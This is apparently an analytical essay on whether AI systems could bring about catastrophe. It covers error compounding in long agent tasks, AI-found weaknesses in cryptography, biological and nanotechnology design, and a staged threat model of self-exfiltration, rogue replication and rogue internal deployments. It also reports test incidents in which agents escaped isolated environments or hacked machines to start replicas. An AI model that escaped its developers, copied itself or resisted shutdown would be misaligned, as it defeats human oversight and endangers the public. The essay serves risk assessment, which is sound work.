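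If every step in a pathway has to succeed, the whole-chain figure is the better guide, and inherited damage adds little to ordinary compounding. A runaway model often wouldn't need every step to succeed. It could survive a lost account or a bad investment, but it would then have to work with the consequences, which the agents in this benchmark did badly. Nearly all the chains have only three bugs, so they can't show what happens after thirty bugs.

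**SWE-Milestone.** Deng and colleagues tested agents on larger pieces of work, 98 milestones from seven software projects, and let them build on their own code throughout. Models scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but none scored above 38.03% when they continued from their own. On scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

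Each score combines the share of required new functions that the agent got working with a measure of how much it broke along the way, so the scores aren't success rates and can't be multiplied to give a residual. Agents kept adding new functions at a nearly steady rate, while damage to functions that had previously worked accumulated. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write code late in a project but couldn't stop this damage from building up. At best, only 13.37% of milestones passed every test.

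### Why later steps go wrong

Real projects differ in too many ways to show why accuracy falls, so Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needed no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time.

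Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5% per turn, yet it was nearly perfect at the start. Its accuracy therefore fell as the task went on, contrary to the p^n model's assumption of constant accuracy.

The growing length of the conversation could have lowered accuracy, and so could the model's own earlier mistakes in it. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long history without errors. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a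 model trained to continue a text in the most likely way will tend to continue a text full of errors with more errors.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to produce correct answers rather than to continue a text, or because they worked out each turn without using their earlier answers.

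Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage six additions at once. The researchers then looked for the longest sum that each reasoning model could get right at least 80% of the time:

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If every addition were a separate step, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 additions. But numbers can be added in any order and in groups, so the chain of dependent steps may be much shorter than 2,176. The task also has only one right action at each point and no way to recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that success at this task is necessary for long work but far from sufficient.

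Reasoning can't fully solve the problem in ChainSWE, where the errors are in the code as well as the conversation. Jin and colleagues found that letting agents keep their whole conversation from one bug to the next hardly changed average success per bug, which was 36.9% with the full conversation and 36.5% without it. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8%. Results were worse when agents summarized their history, perhaps because the summaries left out something they needed later.

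Peng and colleagues report that on another benchmark of very long software projects, none of the 71 runs in which an agent compressed its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Such results are hard to interpret because compression may have caused the failures, or it may have been more common in runs that were already going badly.

Agents can also fail to use information they still have. In an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, an agent filters a shop's listings for new products and, after many more pages, puts a refurbished one in the cart, even though the instruction is still in its context. The study lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots by adding subtasks. As the tasks got longer, the success rates of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet held up fairly well and then collapsed, at a different point in each domain. A constant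 error rate would give a more gradual decline, though the added subtasks may have been harder than the original ones.

Whether errors compound also depends on whether agents catch them, and the best available evidence is discouraging. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The error that led to the failure typically entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases none acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

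This sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents catch a mistake and still finish the job. Its annotations also came from an AI model. The study is more informative about what recovery would take. In 35 of the 95 runs, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

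### Hazard rates

When a task doesn't divide neatly into steps, human working time can take the place of n. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord proposed that for AI agents it is roughly constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. The chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is then

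S(t) = 0.5^(t / T),

where T is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, were close to this prediction. The model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which at a constant hazard rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was above 20%.

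Ord withdrew the constant rate nine months later. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It can be written as

S(t) = 0.5^((t / T)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as before. The rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about 24% each time the length doubles. Newer models had much lower hazard rates overall, but k had hardly changed.

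The table shows how much this matters for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours by giving its chance of success at four task lengths. The last column uses a log-logistic curve, the type METR fits, and assumes the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length in human working time | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Log-logistic |
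|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% | 91% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 270 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% | 9% |
| 2,000 hours | Practically zero | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |

For a 270-hour task, ten times the horizon, k = 0.6 gives 10^0.6 ≈ 3.98 and a success rate of 0.5^3.98 ≈ 6%. Depending on k, a model with the same 50% horizon could succeed at this task 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 5. The last row is the 50% horizon that a catastrophe would require, according to the LessWrong post on short-term danger. But at k = 0.37, a model with a 27-hour horizon would already succeed at a task of that length about once in 30 attempts.

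The exact figures at either end of the table are unreliable. The estimates of k come from models released up to about the end of 2025, and newer models may have different values. The log-logistic curve also fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and the two diverge where there are few observations. Ord notes that, at the short end, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve's, and there isn't enough data to tell which is right.

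### Does the risk of failure really fall during a task?

A value of k below 1 can arise because an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. That would be important for the runaway case, since a model that survived its first month would have better prospects in the second. But it can also arise from a mix of easy and hard tasks, even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Average success then falls from 100% to 75% over the first hour of task length, but only from 47% to 44% between 10 and 20 hours, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks.

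The k within individual tasks may be higher than the k of a curve of success against task length. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a curve can't rule it out. If the curve has a k of 0.6, the k within each task can be 0.6 or any higher value. A value above 1 means that the risk of failure rises as the task goes on.

At a constant hazard rate, two separate runs of a 10-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a 20-hour task is to succeed, because the total exposure is the same. If the early part of a task is the most dangerous, the two short runs have a lower chance of both succeeding, because the agent has to get through that part twice. If the risk rises during the task, they have a higher chance.

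Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no good evidence that any model's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. The results pointed to a rising risk for the five leading models in METR's older set of tasks, but were less clear in the newer set. When Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, none of the ten leading models there showed a clear rise. The test assumes that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task begins like a short one. A rising risk could therefore mean that errors compound, or just that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human working time.

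The reason for the curve's shape doesn't matter for predicting average success over many tasks like METR's, but it matters a lot to someone who can retry the same task, because attempts that share a blind spot fail together. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which repeated runs on METR's tasks all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many failures therefore seem to come from the particular task rather than from bad luck, so extra attempts at a long task probably help much less than they would if they were independent. Each failed attempt also risks being noticed.

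## Pathways that depend on one discovery or design

A pathway that needs only one discovery largely avoids the problem of compounding errors. The model can fail thousands of times in private, at little cost beyond computing power, and only the success matters. The case for taking such pathways seriously has four premises:

1. An AI can reach the key idea by thought alone, without new measurements of the world.
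2. Someone can tell that the idea is right without long experiments.
3. Carrying it out is short, or people can do it.
4. Defenders have little time to respond.

Together the premises remove the need for long autonomous work. If the first or second is false, somebody has to run experiments, which require time, equipment and suppliers who may notice. If the third is false, somebody has to keep a long operation going. If the fourth is false, the idea may work but do only limited harm. None of the premises guarantees that the harm would be catastrophic, and whether it would be is an important question for encryption.

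### A break in widely used encryption

Browsers, banks and phones use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and confirm that software comes from its real maker. The two most common kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which relies on a different problem in number theory. A large quantum computer could break both, so NIST, the US standards agency, began publishing "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematics in 2024.

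In late 2026, AI systems produced two sets of results about cryptography that the public often confused. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes the papers that Anthropic published on November 30 from the weaknesses that AI companies reported privately to the US government and have not described.

The published papers concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions that are the basis of several post-quantum standards. *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results and that AI models wrote Lean proofs of the 132 main theorems. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure, the type the standards use. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026)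 explains that the new algorithm exploits this structure, which the best practical attacks ignore.

The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows far more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets larger. This growth rate alone doesn't determine how many steps the algorithm takes at any particular size, so it isn't necessarily as alarming as it sounds. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a lattice of size n, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

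| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,728 steps |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,744 steps |

The new attack is much better than earlier attacks at the largest size and much worse at the smallest. The real standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, describes the computation needed to break those standards with the new attack as "galactic", far more than earlier attacks need, and those were already infeasible. The group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

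So the second premise needs a checker that verifies the right claim. Lean can confirm that an algorithm has a certain rate of growth, but an attacker needs to know how much computation it would take to break an actual key. Knodel (2026) argues more generally in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough may weaken an assumption behind a system without breaking the system. Some results of the search are reassuring, since Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its theorems strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure.

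**The undisclosed weaknesses.** On December 2, the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects classified systems, told operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptography now in use. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

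This is good evidence for the first premise. The discoveries needed no laboratory, and two companies made them within months of each other. The companies haven't disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses, how much computing power they used, or how much the researchers steered the models, so the depth of the ideas is unknown.

The second premise is also strong here. Anyone can generate a key, attack it and see whether the attack recovers the secret. If an attack takes too much computation to run in full, cryptographers can try it on shorter keys and estimate how much computation longer ones would need. Outsiders have had to rely on inference. Soghoian reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, suspects there is an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that runs on ordinary computers. Valsorda bases this on which algorithms the NSA's guidance flags.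 The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word in their own way.

Cryptographers can call a system broken even when attacks on it are still impractical. The best published attacks on a 256-bit elliptic curve take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, and cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps per second would still need about 40,000 years per key.

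The amount of computing power needed also bears on the third premise. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. It's unclear whether they would need that power to find a better method or to run one they already have. In the first case, a thief who stole the finished method could run it with little computing power. In the second, breaking each key would take a lot of computing power, so an attacker would use the method only on a few valuable targets.

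People can do the rest, since intelligence agencies already employ staff to intercept and read messages. But reading messages, even on a huge scale, doesn't by itself kill millions of people. Forging digital signatures is more dangerous, because a device may accept an attacker's software as a genuine update. The attacker would still have to reach the devices and sabotage many of them at once, so a catastrophe would probably need a long operation as well as the discovery.

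The fourth premise looks weakest in this case because the replacement encryption standards already exist. Google recommended in March that organizations finish moving to them by 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*), and Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own moves by mid-2027. VandeHei reports that the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer, and that the government asked the companies to pause this line of work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian cites, calls the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

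Someone who holds the fourth premise has three good replies. First, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied. Second, some devices have their cryptography built in, so owners may have to replace the hardware. Third, defenders had months of notice only because the companies that found the weaknesses reported them. A hostile government that found them first, or stole them, would have kept quiet. Soghoian also warns that a rushed migration can take important systems down, which limits how fast defenders can safely move.

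The fourth premise is therefore true of old messages and old hardware, but mostly false of a well-run service that can change its software in a week. In cases between these, whether the premise holds depends on who makes the discovery first.

### Biological design

The stages of a biological pathway are design, making, testing and release, and AI has advanced furthest in design. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound their targets.

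That success rate is high compared with the rate for rare ideas in mathematics. If each design independently has an 11% chance of success, a batch of 20 has about a 90% chance of containing at least one success. This gives the first premise some support in the case of proteins, although the models learned from decades of other people's laboratory measurements.

The second premise is much weaker. OpenAI's researchers needed a laboratory to find out which designs belonged to the 11%, and binding is one of the easier properties to test. A protein that binds its target may still fail in a cell or a patient. For a new agent meant to cause a pandemic, the decisive properties are how it spreads among people and how ill it makes them, which depend on bodies, behavior and immunity across a whole population. Computer models and laboratory tests give only rough indications of these properties, so an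 attacker would have no test comparable to breaking one's own key and could not be confident of the result before release.

People who take the pathway seriously reply that an attacker may not need to be confident that a design will work. A group that doesn't mind failing could act on a design with a small chance of working, and a small chance of millions of deaths is still a grave risk. They also point out that an attacker can use an agent whose properties are already known. This second point is a strong reply about biological risk as a whole, but it describes a different pathway, in which the AI contributes knowledge and practical help and no deep idea is necessary.

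Trials with novices have directly tested the third premise, which concerns practical help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they attempted five tasks that together stand in for laboratory work with viruses. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

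The main comparison is weak evidence because so few participants succeeded. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. A pooled estimate put that group's chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the novices' chance of success or cut it by about a quarter. The models tested were also more than a year older than the leading models of December 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

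Language models help novices far more with computer-based tasks than with hands-on lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. A model can explain a lab procedure, but it can't see that a sample looks wrong or practice a technique for the user.

An attacker might recruit trained people instead. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did so in the early 1990s. It had money, scientists and several years, but its attempts with biological agents killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and it turned to chemical weapons. Danzig and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, attribute much of this failure to the scientists' lack of practical know-how. The cult had no AI to consult, so its record is only partial evidence about a similar group today.

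The fourth premise is stronger for biology than for encryption, because defenders can't install a replacement for the human immune system. The first authorization of a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in a Western country came about 11 months after the publication of the virus's genome. That was very fast for a vaccine, but well over a million people had already died.

### Molecular nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) contains the best-known argument that a sufficiently intelligent AI could kill everyone with a single design. In his example, the AI emails orders to companies that make proteins on request, then persuades or pays someone who doesn't know the plan to combine them. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds tougher machines out of diamond-like material. These machines copy themselves, spread unnoticed and kill everyone at the same moment.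 Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what such an AI could do, because he thinks a much smarter mind would find something better.

The third and fourth premises are easy to see in the story. People do the physical work without understanding it, there is no long campaign, and nobody notices until it is too late. The scenario is so demanding because the AI has to get an entire new technology right with almost no practice.

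The idea that such machines are possible comes mainly from K. Eric Drexler, whose *Nanosystems* (1992) analyzed factories that would position single molecules mechanically. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to control individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs needed no such fingers and pointed to enzymes, which already assemble molecules precisely. Enzymes show that molecular machines can exist, but they are soft and work in water, so they are weak evidence that stiff diamond machinery is possible.

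In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, attacked the first premise. The equations that govern electrons in matter are well known, but solving them exactly soon becomes impossible as electrons are added. Suppose we record each electron's position on a coarse grid of 10 × 10 × 10 points. Describing one electron then takes 1,000 numbers, describing two takes a million, and describing the 50 electrons in five water molecules takes 10^150. Electrons are interchangeable, which removes many duplicates, but about 10^85 numbers remain, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

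Physicists therefore use approximations, and they learn how far to trust each one by comparing it with measurements. titotal's main example is the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to move through a material. Standard approximations can get it badly wrong, but experimenters can often measure it quite easily. More intelligence would help the AI choose better approximations, but the AI would still have trouble knowing which ones fail for a material nobody has made.

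Yudkowsky answers with the example of protein folding. Critics once told him that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold, and then DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it well in 2020 on ordinary hardware. This is a good answer to the argument from exact equations, because AlphaFold learned regularities that made solving the equations unnecessary. But it learned them from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over decades, and no such record exists for diamond-like machines. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* (2023), titotal reviewed the research on building these machines and found mostly simulations by a few people, with very little laboratory work.

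A related dispute concerns how much a mind can infer from little evidence. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. titotal replied in another post that the frames would not be enough to distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's. A rough calculation supports titotal. At the Earth's surface, the corrections from general relativity are around one part in a billion, or about a nanometer over a fall of one meter. If a webcam pixel covers a millimeter, that difference is a million times too small to see. Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be among the candidates, which may be true, but an engineer has to know which candidate is right.

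Drexler's better reply to this kind of objection was that an engineer doesn't need to predict everything. A bridge builder who can't calculate the exact strength of a beam uses a thicker one. An AI could similarly restrict itself to parts whose behavior it can predict with a wide margin. The margin matters because one faulty part could make the whole machine fail. If a machine has 20 new parts, and the AI has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right without testing, the machine has about a 12% chance of working. At 99% per part, the chance is about 82%. A real nanofactory would have far more than 20 parts, so the chance for each part would need to be well above 99%.

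Defenders of the argument can also concede that the AI would need a few experiments. Molecular events are fast, and an AI could test thousands of designs at once. This seems more plausible than a perfect first attempt. The first premise is the weakest here, however, and an AI that makes up for it with experiments needs a laboratory, money, supplies and people for as long as the tests last, all without anyone becoming suspicious.

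### A new learning algorithm

In the last case, the discovery is a way to build a much more capable AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes it in *"Brain in a box in a basement"* (2025), the first part of a series called *Foom & Doom*. Byrnes thinks that the human cortex runs a fairly simple, general learning algorithm with something essential that language models lack, and that someone will eventually find an algorithm of that kind. Once a system that uses it does anything impressive, he expects that getting from there to superintelligence will take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research, which ten people could do in three years or less.

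In this scenario, a small group with one good idea could overtake everyone else before outsiders understood that anything had changed, whereas the gradual automation of AI research involves a very large number of improvements that add up.

Byrnes's main evidence for the first premise is the brain, which learns to do science from a single lifetime of experience, using about as much power as a dim light bulb. In an earlier post on hardware, Byrnes guessed that 10^14 operations per second would probably be enough to match it. Twenty years of learning at that rate would take about 6 × 10^22 operations, some 300 times fewer than the research group Epoch AI estimates for training GPT-4. If that is right, a small group could afford the computers. But an efficient learner can exist without having a simple design, or one that people can find by thinking. Evolution may have built in many specialized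 parts that are all necessary.

The history of AI offers some support for both sides. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered an image recognition contest with a neural network they had trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and the field changed course within a few years. Yet this small group added the last piece to a much larger body of work. The type of network dated from the 1980s, and the result also depended on more than a million labeled images that others had assembled.

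Their contest had a quick checker, and the lack of one is the biggest difficulty for Byrnes's scenario. To learn whether an algorithm is good, researchers have to train a system with it, and a small test can mislead them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In small experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing power, so a small-scale comparison would have underrated them.

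Byrnes can answer that a brain-like algorithm would need little computing, even for a full test. That answer is consistent, but it is in tension with his expectation that the new approach will look irrelevant until shortly before it becomes very powerful. If early versions look unimpressive, their inventors have no good sign that they are making progress, and they can't search step by step as a mathematician with a proof checker can. The lack of visible progress that would leave the world little warning would also make the algorithm harder to find.

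Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had disputed the fourth premise in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is valuable enough to attract money and attention. Byrnes agrees that this describes language models but denies that it must hold for their successor. Critics also ask why nobody has found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes replies that people could have asked the same about any method shortly before its discovery.

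Another objection, that language models may reach superintelligence before a rival approach gets started, has become stronger since Byrnes wrote. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it harder to argue that language models can't find deep new ideas. They also make it more likely that a language model, rather than a few people in a basement, would find the next algorithm. That would strengthen the first premise but weaken the part of the story about an obscure group, because the strongest models belong to large companies.

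A successful discovery would harm nobody by itself. The new AI would still have to gain and keep power over people who might resist, so the third premise holds only if that takes very little time. Byrnes expects the system to be capable enough to manage a long campaign. If so, one brief insight by a few researchers would produce an AI that can act autonomously for as long as the rest of the pathway requires.

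## Pathways that depend on sustained action

Some catastrophic pathways require a long series of ordinary steps done correctly, but no new discovery. The main example is self-exfiltration followed by autonomous replication, in which the escaped model keeps copying itself to more computers. Others are long network intrusions and slow sabotage inside an organization. Whether these pathways require an AI that can work alone for months, as they seem to, depends on which stages need continued success and which need to succeed only once.

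### Self-exfiltration and replication

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers a scenario in which a large population of AI agents that nobody controls earn money, acquire computers and avoid shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to this. It estimated that the agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for email fraud in which criminals impersonate a company's staff or suppliers. The estimate does not establish that AI agents could take this share from the criminals who already compete for it.

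*RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, divides replication into 20 families of tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying weights out, setting up on new computers and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of five models, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, given ten attempts at each task. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

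A model that succeeds on 7% of single attempts has about even odds of succeeding at least once in ten, but a runaway model may not get ten attempts.

AISI's later tests showed fast gains in self-replication, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. But *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found a substantial gap between doing the component tasks and replicating under realistic conditions. It compared RepliBench with a more positive 2025 study by Pan and colleagues. Neither showed a model replicating for a sustained period while it also had to find resources and avoid detection.

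The stages differ in how much continued success they need:

| Stage | Success needed |
|---|---|
| Leaving | Once |
| Obtaining computing power | Once per machine, and again whenever the AI loses one |
| Earning money | Continued, unless the AI steals enough money or computing power |
| Persisting | Continued |
| Growing | Repeated, though most attempts can fail |

A model trying to escape its developer's control needs to get only one working copy running elsewhere, provided nobody noticed its earlier failures. How long this takes depends partly on connection speed. Copying a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about nine days at 10 megabits per second. A developer that limits outgoing traffic can therefore give itself much more time to detect the copying. The model doesn't need to copy itself out if anyone can already download its weights.

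Two incidents in 2026 show that agents can get past a boundary in different ways. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing used a previously unknown software flaw to get from an isolated environment to the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, although the prompt described the test environment as a simulation without access. Neither company has reported that the agents copied their own weights, so these were not cases of self-exfiltration.

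**Obtaining computing power.** *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes experiments by the research group Palisade in which agents broke into other computers and started working replicas there. Live in the Future reports a best success rate of 81%, but under favorable conditions. The target machines had suitable processors and ran a vulnerable application that a competent administrator would have patched, and the researchers had told the agents to replicate.

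Smaller models need less hardware, so they can run on more machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. In their tests at Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

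**Earning money.** Suppose a large model needs a machine that rents for $20 an hour. Renting it for nine months would cost about $130,000, and a missed payment could end the run. But a single theft could cover the bill. In 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in one operation. An AI that runs on stolen computing power can skip this stage.

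The persistence stage has no fixed end, and experiments have only begun to test it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduced a scenario in which an automated process repeatedly scales down the services an agent has deployed. This is closer to real persistence than a test that ends when the agent's first copy starts running, but the process runs on a schedule and doesn't search for the agent or learn from how the agent last escaped.

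In February and March 2026, METR studied the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies. These are agents that run without their developer's knowledge or permission, possibly on the developer's own computers. Agents running there would not need to leave or earn money. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to a machine-generated digest, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down.

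METR's account also includes a motive, which 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains. Training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and more computing power is often useful. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, according to Vermes's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*. The finding is therefore already dated for the models of December 2026.

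Zhou and Freeman think that a replicator on small devices might double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months, as long as there were enough suitable devices. Defenders would have to remove about a fifth of the copies every day to keep the number steady. Growth therefore makes up for many individual failures, but only if the early population survives long enough to grow.

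### Long network intrusions

An intruder in the network of a bank or a power company can steal secrets or wait for a chance to do damage. In 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The group may have spent much of that time waiting, so keeping access for five years could involve far fewer dependent steps than working for five years.

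AISI tested how well an AI can break into a cyber range, or simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the range as having strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents started with network access but no login for the company's systems, and had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password in the research part of the network. AISI gave them this objective and no other guidance.

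| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the network. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be very high for a task of this kind.

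The test conditions made the models' task easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models skip part of the intended route by reaching protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on.

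These conditions make the result a poor estimate of how often the models would succeed against a defended company. They weaken the finding that the models could carry out original security research over many hours less. Zorz reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The run therefore required some insight as well as sustained autonomous work.

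The task in Zero Energy ended as soon as the agent recovered the password, so it tested the part of an intrusion that only has to succeed once. A group that wants to stay in a network for five years also has to keep its access through software updates, password changes and staff who investigate odd events.

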